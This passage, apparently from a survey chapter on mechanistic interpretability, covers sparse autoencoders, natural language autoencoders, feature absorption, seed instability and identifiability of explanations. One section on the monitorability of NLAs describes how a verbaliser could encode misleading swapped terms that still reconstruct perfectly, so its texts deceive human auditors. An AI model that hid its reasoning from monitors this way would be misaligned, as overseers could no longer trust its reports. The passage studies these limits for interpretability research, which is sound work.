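The small transformer that learned modular addition shows how this could happen. Its method places numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network can do this with multiplication and subtraction, because

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

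For 9 and 5 this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees.

Suppose a network works with the numbers 0 to 112, and one of its units computes the cosine of each number's angle on a circle that the numbers go around four times. The numbers that activate it most are 0, 28, 85, 56 and 57. A reader who knows about the circle can predict the unit's activation for every number. Somebody who saw only this list would probably call the unit noisy, and a label that just listed the numbers would leave out how the activation rises and falls between them.

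One response is to require explanations to use human concepts anyway. Zhang and Wang say that each unit of an explanation must be interpretable to humans, because otherwise the explanation could correctly identify the parts responsible for an output without helping anyone understand what happened. For example, an auditor who learns that latent 4,812 caused a refusal hasn't learned much if nobody knows what the latent means.

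The other response is that people can learn new concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts, represented as directions that distinguished its preferred continuations from weaker ones. They kept the concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four were better at finding its moves in new positions.

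This experiment tests people's predictions before and after a lesson. It suggests that human interpretability should depend on what people can learn as well as what they already know. But four grandmasters are a small sample, and chess is a favourable case because a strong program can provide the right answers. The grandmasters could also have learned to use a concept without being able to explain it. Nobody can give expert lessons on each of the millions of latents in a large SAE, so for most of them a short label in familiar words is still the practical standard.

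The two positions disagree less about the goal than about when an analyst should give up on interpreting a unit. An analyst who accepts only familiar concepts from the start will mistake the Fourier method for noise. But if the analyst always assumes there is an unfamiliar concept to learn, no unit can ever count as uninterpretable. A fair compromise is to count an unfamiliar concept as interpretable once somebody can teach it well enough for others to make correct predictions with it.

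### Turning activations into free text

Labels describe units one at a time. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, skips the dictionary and describes a whole activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models from two modified copies of the model under study:

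1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short text z about it.
2. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h, and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

Both copies first train on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of these summaries, because reconstruction alone would not require readable English. The trained NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

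The texts an NLA produces can be useful for debugging. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts suggested that the model represented these users as native speakers of that language, often before the prompt gave any clear evidence of this. This led researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

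The texts also contain many fabrications, such as quotations that never appeared in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about general themes in its input were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for themes that recur across several tokens and checking conclusions with other methods.

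Šekrst and Geld think the problem goes deeper than invented details, because reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, but not whether it explains what the activation does. In their example, a text says that an activation appears on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second could be false without lowering the score, even though it is the one an auditor cares about.

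Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a text damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the topic also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that reconstruction depends on how close the claims are to the right topic, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closest. The experiment deleted only claims about the input text, so it didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

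*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that started from deliberately false summaries. Although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA's claims were mostly implausible too, so the result may be weaker evidence about larger models.

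*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. If the verbaliser swaps "reward" and "penalty" in every text and the reconstructor swaps them back, the reconstructions stay the same, but the texts mislead a human reader. In practice, these autoencoders seem to rely little on such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly.

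Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from NLA texts. A language-model judge had to choose the true account of a conversation from several versions that differed in one or two claims. A score of 0% means the evidence didn't help, and 100% means a perfect ranking. With the NLA's text as evidence, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. With the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. Judges did much better when they used the Qwen NLA's texts to identify which of several different conversations an activation came from.

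Nobody has yet published a direct reply to Šekrst and Geld, but *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. Mossing also worked on the original NLAs. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B had to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. It was usually more accurate when given NLA texts about its own activations than when given the documents. Identifying what an activation contains can therefore reveal information that is missing from the model's answers when it is asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by adding a reward from a fact-checking judge, but the judge can check only claims about the input.

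The improvements didn't help determine whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer, which is a question about causes. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about the hint's influence. Denamganaï's results make that explanation less likely, at least for other models. On a similar task, a linear probe could read the hint's influence from the activations, but the NLA texts never mentioned the hint.

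Šekrst and Geld propose testing such explanations by editing them. If changing a claim about what a state does leaves the reconstruction the same, the score is not evidence for that claim. If the reconstruction changes, the analyst can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a poem in which Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". When they replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the NLA's text, Claude changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

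## Why the criteria conflict

Any one criterion is easy to meet if the others are ignored. The raw activations are perfectly faithful, and a dictionary with a single latent labelled "text" is very sparse and easy to read. But improving a description by one criterion usually makes it worse by another, and the reasons differ for each pair of criteria.

### Faithfulness against sparsity

Researchers usually show this conflict as a curve. They train SAEs with different limits on the number of active latents, or different penalties, and plot reconstruction error against L0. The error falls as L0 rises. Hu and colleagues measured two points on such a curve with TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs explained 79.6% of the variance with 20 active latents and 88.7% with 50. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 78.7% and 87.4%.

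Sparsity and accurate reconstruction conflict partly because a limit on active latents forces the SAE to leave out the weakest features. If a feature has its own perpendicular direction and a strength of z, leaving it out adds z² to the squared error, so many weak features can add up to a large error.

The L1 penalty also damages the features that the SAE keeps. For one such feature, the loss is

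(z − f)² + λf,

which is smallest at f = z − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE rebuilds a feature of strength 1 at only 0.9, and drops any feature of strength 0.1 or less. This error, called shrinkage, comes from the training penalty and tells us nothing about the network. TopK SAEs avoid it because they limit the number of active latents directly.

### Larger dictionaries

A larger dictionary can reduce the error and L0 at the same time, but the required size grows quickly as L0 falls. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 active latents from a dictionary of 1,000. Matching that number takes about 126,000 entries with 5 active latents, and 2.6 × 10²³ entries with one. Each entry also becomes more specific, because it has to replace several more general ones.

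The limit of this process is one latent per data point. For every activation xᵢ in the training data, the dictionary contains the direction xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖, and its latent fires only on that activation, at strength ‖xᵢ‖. L0 is 1 and the error is zero. Sharkey and colleagues call this result "clearly less interpretable". A latent's label could at most identify which token of which text the activation came from. The dictionary is just a copy of the data, so it explains nothing and would not help with a new activation.

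Description length penalises this solution because it counts the bits in the dictionary. The curve of error against L0 leaves those bits out, so an analyst who uses only that curve to compare dictionaries of different sizes may choose the one that has memorised more. Computing requirements do limit dictionary size in practice. Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes.

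### Feature splitting

Long before that limit, latents become narrower than the concepts a person would choose. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. One of their smaller dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one that fired mostly on the letters, one on the digits, and one on base64 that decodes to ordinary text.

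Sparsity favors splitting general latents into more specific ones. One latent for Siamese cats can replace two active latents, one for cats and one for the breed, but a dictionary built this way no longer has a latent for cats in general.

Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem. The third base64 latent revealed a distinction that Bricken and colleagues had not expected the model to make. An analyst can also regroup narrow latents if their directions are similar. But someone who wants to detect every mention of a cat has to find the latents for all the breeds, and may not know when they have found them all.

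### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent stays in the dictionary and seems to work. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied it in latents that appear to detect a word's first letter.

Suppose words starting with "e" make up 10% of tokens, and "elephant" makes up 1%. The network adds a direction e to the activation for every word starting with "e", and also adds a direction h for "elephant". The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE can use one latent for each direction, or its elephant latent can absorb the letter direction. In the second case, the elephant latent has the direction (e + h)/√2 and fires at strength √2 on "elephant", while the letter latent stays off for that word.

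| | Separate latents | Absorbed letter |
|---|---|---|
| Letter latent fires on | 10% of tokens | 9% of tokens |
| Elephant latent fires on | 1% of tokens | 1% of tokens |
| Average active latents per token | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average sum of strengths (L1) | 0.11 | 0.104 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is identical either way, so the sparsity penalty determines the outcome, and training produces a letter latent with an exception for "elephant". The encoder can easily create this exception by projecting the activation onto e − h, which gives 1 for "eagle" and 0 for "elephant". The network represents "elephant" like any other word starting with "e", so the exception exists only in the description. The latent that Kim and colleagues found for words beginning with "sta", except "state", has the same form.

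If every word starting with "e" has its own direction, the same saving is possible for each. With a large enough dictionary, the letter latent might never fire.

*A is for Absorption* compared latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with linear probes trained to identify a word's first letter. The latents varied widely in accuracy, and no SAE matched the probes. The letter could therefore be read from the activations along a single direction, but the latents that seemed to represent it missed some words. In one case, the letter latent did not activate, and an absorbing latent carried the letter information that the model used. The cleanest letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of roughly 25 to 100. Tuning the SAEs' settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

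*Tree SAE* (2026) explains how researchers measure absorption and splitting. They train a linear probe to find the letter's direction, and use a second probe, restricted to a few latents, to select those that best detect the letter. The absorption rate measures how often those latents fail to detect it. To identify splitting, they check whether an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected).

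The boundary between splitting and absorption depends partly on that threshold. In the elephant example, the letter latent has perfect precision and 90% recall, so its F1 is 0.947. Adding the elephant latent raises F1 by 0.053, to 1, which would count as splitting. If "elephant" made up only 5% of the words starting with "e", the rise would be 0.026, and the letter latent's failure to fire on "elephant" would count as absorption.

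It is harmless for a latent that tracks a letter to miss some cases, but a latent for requests to write malware could miss some too. Reading the texts that activate it would not reveal the missed requests, because all of those texts would fit the label.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They arrange the latents in nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls, so that the smallest dictionary is part of the next one, and so on. Every dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up all the errors:

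L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + sparsity penalty,

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ the next one, and so on.

Suppose the letter latent is in the small dictionary and the elephant latent is only in the larger one. If the letter latent stays off for "elephant", the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error on that word rises from 1 to 2. The extra error adds 0.01 to the average loss, while absorption lowers the L1 penalty by only 0.006λ. Absorption would lower the average loss only if λ were above about 1.7, which is unrealistically high because it would shrink a feature of strength 1 to 0.15.

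Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had less absorption and gave better results when probes could use only a few latents, but reconstruction was slightly worse. The example shows one way reconstruction can get worse. The small dictionary has no latent for "elephant", so it can reduce its error by tilting the letter latent towards the average activation for words starting with "e", which is e + 0.1h. The larger dictionary shares that latent, so its reconstruction of "eagle" then contains a small "elephant" component. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging in a 2025 paper, and found that it was worse in narrower SAEs.

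The remedy also doesn't help if the letter and elephant latents are both in the smallest dictionary, because absorbing the letter then saves as much as before.

### Exact units and short labels

Faithfulness conflicts with human interpretability because units are complicated and labels are short. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the encoder uses 2,304 weights to determine when one latent fires. At 7 bits each, those weights take up about 16,000 bits, while a ten-word label drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary contains at most 133 bits.

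A short label can still be accurate if it names something the reader already knows. The label "Texas" doesn't list any towns, but a reader can work out that it covers El Paso. This works only when the unit matches the reader's concept. Otherwise the label either has to list the exceptions, which makes it long, or leaves out some of the unit's behaviour.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists the names that activate some latents for Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on Beijing and seven other Chinese cities, so "large Chinese cities" is a good label. Another fires on Beijing, Seoul, the biblical book 1 Maccabees and the choreographer Ulysses Dove. The label "Asian capitals" fits only two of these, and a list of all four is accurate but doesn't explain what they have in common.

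The analyst could replace the second latent with a unit that is easier to label, such as a direction that a probe finds for Asian capitals. The label would then fit, but the description would leave out whatever the original latent contributed for the other two names, so either the label or the reconstruction has to be approximate.

### Whether the conflict is necessary

These cases suggest a general argument that no description can satisfy all the criteria:

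1. A faithful description includes every detail that affects what the network computes.
2. A capable network uses a great many details, including rare exceptions.
3. If only a few units can be active at once, each must carry more detail, so the units become more specific and more numerous.
4. People understand a unit through a short label that uses concepts they know or can learn.
5. Most of these specific units don't match such concepts closely.

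It would follow that no description of a capable network can be completely faithful, very sparse and easy to understand.

The premise about details is plausible because a network needs many particular facts just to recognise objects. How much completeness matters depends on the purpose, since an analyst may not need every detail. The premise about specific units holds only if the analyst wants fewer active units than the network uses. If each activation is a sum of a few directions, a dictionary of those directions is both exact and sparse.

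The weakest premise is that the units won't match human concepts, because much of the evidence for it comes from SAEs, which can create mismatches of their own. In the elephant example, a faithful and readable description exists, and it uses only 0.01 more active latents per token than the description with the hole. Its L0 is therefore slightly higher, but a lower L0 doesn't always mean a simpler description, so the example doesn't show that simplicity and human concepts are incompatible.

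The limited size of an SAE's dictionary may also explain part of the conflict. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAE reconstructions reduced GPT-2 Small's performance by 10% when the SAEs were trained on data from one task, and by 40% when they were trained on the full range of text. Hu and colleagues (2025) conjecture that an SAE of limited size, trained on a large collection of text, often captures only the most dominant structures. If so, the usual trade-off reflects the training method as much as the network.

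### High scores on two criteria at once

The 2026 paper by Hu and colleagues provides the best evidence that faithfulness and sparsity need not conflict. They trained several kinds of SAE on four language models, using text from Wikipedia and names from Wikidata. Within each setting, the SAEs had the same training data and dictionary size. The ranges below cover six combinations of model and data, each averaged over six layers.

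| Type of SAE | Variance explained | "Stability" |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 74–87% | 79–89% |
| TopK with 50 active latents | 86–92% | 39–54% |
| BiJumpReLU | 95–97% | 98–99.8% |

BiJumpReLU is a new design in which a latent fires only if its value is above a learned positive threshold or below a learned negative one. The thresholds can filter out interference between overlapping directions. Suppose no two directions overlap by more than 0.05, and five features are active at strength 1. Projecting onto an inactive direction can give up to 0.25, which a ReLU would let through. Projecting onto an active direction gives at least 0.8, so any threshold between 0.25 and 0.8 separates active features from inactive ones.

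Hu and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist under certain conditions, one of which is that active features can't be too weak. If one of the five had a strength of only 0.3, its projection could be as low as 0.1, and no threshold would work in every case. The thresholds select the right latents but don't make their strengths exact, so a feature of strength 1 could still read as 0.8 or 1.2.

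Hu and colleagues' "stability" score measures how distinguishable latents are. It does not measure seed stability, because they trained no second SAE to see whether it would find the same latents. The score uses the overlap condition μ < 1/(2K − 1). For each share q, they set μ to the overlap that this share of latent pairs stays within, and K to the number of active latents that this share of inputs stays within. The score is the largest q at which μ and K satisfy the condition.

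The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has about 221,000 latents, so if 99.8% of pairs stay within the limit, each latent still overlaps too much with more than 400 others on average. The uniqueness theorem applies only if every pair stays within the limit. The 99.8% score therefore suggests that confusable pairs are a small minority, but it doesn't prove that each activation has only one sparse description.

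The 2026 paper doesn't report L0, the average number of active latents, for the BiJumpReLU SAEs. In the 2025 paper, SAEs with a similar design but only positive thresholds explained 99.8% to 99.9% of the variance with an L0 of 8.3 to 9.6, far better than the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

However, the dictionaries were very large for the amount of data. In 2026, Hu and colleagues used about 220,000 latents for 300,000 activations per layer, or roughly 1.4 activations per latent, compared with about 61,000 in the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained. In the main experiments of the 2025 paper, dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had more than 36,000 latents for about 20,000 names. With nine active latents per name, the average latent would fire on about five names, and one of the Beijing latents fires only on "Beijing".

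These dictionaries come much closer than those of ordinary SAEs to having one latent per data point. In the 2025 paper, reconstruction became nearly perfect only when the dictionary passed a certain size, which grew with the amount of data. Hu and colleagues conclude that more data contain more fundamental units, but a dictionary that memorised its data would show the same pattern. Neither paper reports testing the SAEs on activations they had not trained on, which would help settle the question. Memorisation can't explain the whole result, though, because the ReLU and TopK SAEs did worse with equally large dictionaries.

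### Matching human concepts

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the latents were monosemantic. For each latent, they took up to ten inputs that activated it and used a language model, with human checks, to find the largest group that one specific concept could cover. The latent's score was that group's share of the inputs. SAEs with more distinguishable latents tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of data, model and SAE type. But the score favors narrow latents, because a latent that fires on only one input automatically gets 100%.

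A harder test used HowNet, a database in which experts annotated words with basic concepts such as "capital" and "morning". For each of 2,135 concepts, Hu and colleagues searched every layer for the latent whose activating words matched the concept best. In three language models, the average F1 score was only 0.31 to 0.35. On average, 62% to 69% of the words that activated the best latent belonged to the concept, but those matching words made up only 23% to 27% of the concept's words. Only about 1% of concepts corresponded to a single latent.

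Combinations of latents did much better, with average F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.82, but needed an average of 54 to 62 latents per concept. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence that the latents are fine-grained parts from which networks compose human concepts. But the search used the human categories to choose which latents to combine, and latents that fire on only a few words can be combined to match many different categories. Running the same search on random sets of words would show how much of the match comes from the search.

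If these results hold on new data, a description can be both sparse and highly faithful, but its units would still match people's concepts poorly. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the concept "capital" took 126 latents.

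## Whether there is one right description

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single setting of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. If two contradictory explanations both meet the standards, the standards can't show which is right.

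Descriptions of neural networks can fail to be unique in three ways. An SAE may find different latents when trained with a different random seed. A larger dictionary may divide the same activations into different units. Even with the units fixed, several algorithms may fit what the network does with them.

### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which determines an SAE's initial weights.

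Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They ran an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

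With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The latent it was matched with in another SAE activated on fragments of longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. An analyst with a single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that appear with other seeds.

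Differences between seeds don't prove that there are several best dictionaries, since there could be a single one with the lowest loss that training fails to reach. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which are dictionaries that no small change would improve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats variation between seeds as estimation error, separate from non-identifiability. Better training could reduce estimation error, but it wouldn't help decide between two equally good dictionaries.

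More training data does help, though reconstruction is a poor guide to how much an analyst needs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, 25 million tokens were enough to preserve the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Far fewer latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared latent:

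| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token instead of the number for each token. The table doesn't compare different seeds. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. Agreement between different seeds may therefore be lower than in the table.

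Changing the training objective can also make latents more consistent across seeds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a 70-million-parameter model. Across three seeds, the share of live latents that met the strict standard rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, most latents were dead with the penalty. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 were live. About 600 of those (35%) were shared across seeds, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't test a smaller dictionary without the penalty.

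### Different directions in the same subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. To study the latents that fail to reappear, they measured how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). In SAEs trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

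The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. This still damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did. An unstable latent could still matter on rare inputs without changing these averages much.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but at similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues could avoid this drop in explained variance by pooling latents from several TopK runs and building a new SAE from those that reappeared most often.

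They also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupied much the same part of activation space. Two SAEs can share a subspace but no latents. Suppose one SAE has three latents in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane exactly with at most two active latents. If the points are spread evenly around the centre, neither set is sparser. But every latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a comparison of individual latents would find no match.

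One reply to the seed problem is therefore that a description may be unique up to a subspace, and that this is enough. That works for an analyst who wants to delete the whole plane, since both SAEs identify the same plane, but it is less useful to somebody who wants to know what each latent means. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data generated from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, so there was a right description to find. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but didn't find those 20, and the latents they learned for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

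The shared subspaces in GPT-2 are also much bigger than a plane. By one measure of dimension, the unstable latents spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. We learn little about any one latent from knowing that two runs share a subspace this large. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that some latents may be unstable for other reasons.

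*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matching latents do the same thing in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into activations for other systems to use. Li ablated a latent in one SAE, separately ablated its match in an SAE from another seed, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

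The pairs passed at rates of 12%, 41% and 70% in three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions, so SAEs from different seeds often find latents with the same effect. Similar directions did not guarantee the same effect. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching encoder and decoder directions failed.

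Li also tried to imitate each latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 poorly matched pairs, and at most 11 of them passed this way. So an edit based on one seed's unmatched latent usually has no equivalent in another seed's SAE. The shared-subspace explanation could still be right, because two SAEs can cover the same directions with latents that fire on different inputs.

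### Different dictionary sizes

Even if every seed gave the same latents, the analyst would still have to choose the dictionary's size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

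Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries by inserting latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching. Suppose a small SAE reconstructs the activation (1, 0) exactly. Inserting a duplicate of its active latent changes the output to (2, 0) and raises the squared error from 0 to 1. If the small SAE instead missed part of the activation, inserting a latent that supplies that part would lower the error.

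Leask and colleagues found two kinds of latents when they compared larger and smaller SAEs for GPT-2. Adding "novel" latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error, which shows that it was incomplete. "Reconstruction" latents mostly repeated what the smaller SAE already represented, so they could only replace similar latents. By adding the novel latents and swapping in the others, they moved step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each step.

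Small SAEs leave things out, which is a reason to train bigger ones, but some latents in the bigger SAEs don't seem to be atomic. Each of these resembled several latents in the smaller SAEs, like the "blue square" latent in Smith's example of coloured shapes. To break such latents up, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into units such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which resembled latents from smaller SAEs.

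The Einstein example is weaker evidence than it appears. Prieto and colleagues found that separate features can get similar directions just because they occur together, so a meta-SAE might split the Einstein direction into "scientist" and "Germany" even if the model doesn't build it from those features. Leask and colleagues don't rule out canonical units. They recommend either looking for them with other methods or choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task.

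### Many algorithms for one small network

Méloux and colleagues removed both sources of disagreement by using the neurons themselves as units. They studied networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits, sets of neurons and connections that produce the behaviour by themselves, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

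A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that its output is 0, 1 or 2. An analyst who counts any output above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, while one who sets the cut-off at 1.5 will conclude that it computes AND. Both interpretations fit all the activations, but they lead to different accounts of the next layer.

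Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that acted like its variables when given the values they take on another input. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one candidate.

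The counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, while a language model's components must handle a huge variety of text, and that variety could rule out many interpretations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although there was no clear further drop after four gates. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models but think someone would have to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

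### Two pathways and the value of interventions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with two internal parts, A and B. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to both parts and outputs Y = A OR B, so Y always equals X. To test a circuit, the analyst sets every part outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still right.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
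|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of circuit {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all work perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out {A, B}, the only complete account, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

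Direct interventions can settle the question. When X is 0 and the analyst sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but {B} predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains.

Researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. This is a good reply to the claim that explanations of networks can never be unique, because if one of the candidate explanations is exactly right, further interventions can only reduce the number that pass. But it is hard to know which interventions to try, since a second pathway in a large network may be active only in certain contexts. The 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed a test that used interventions.

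### When any algorithm fits any network

The result of an intervention also depends on how the analyst translates between the network and the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of using interventions to test whether an algorithm describes a network. Roughly, the description is correct if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. To find the corresponding change, the analyst needs a map between activations and variables, and most researchers use linear maps.

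Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test needs this restriction. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions it can match any neural network to any algorithm, so passing the test is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that an activation still contains enough information to identify the input. A powerful map can calculate any variable in the algorithm from that activation, even if the network never computes the variable. When the analyst changes the variable, the map can produce a new activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires, but the map is then doing the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

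Linear maps are too simple to do this much, but they work only if the network represents its variables linearly. The onion networks don't, so a linear test could reject the right algorithm for them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without some assumption about how networks encode information, there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Counting a map's length as part of the explanation would penalise the most complex maps, but the analyst would still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a longer map.

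### Analysts who make different choices

In practice, analysts run one method with one set of options rather than listing every explanation that fits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much those options matter for GPT-2 Small on a standard task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave the keys to" with the right name. The question matters legally because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

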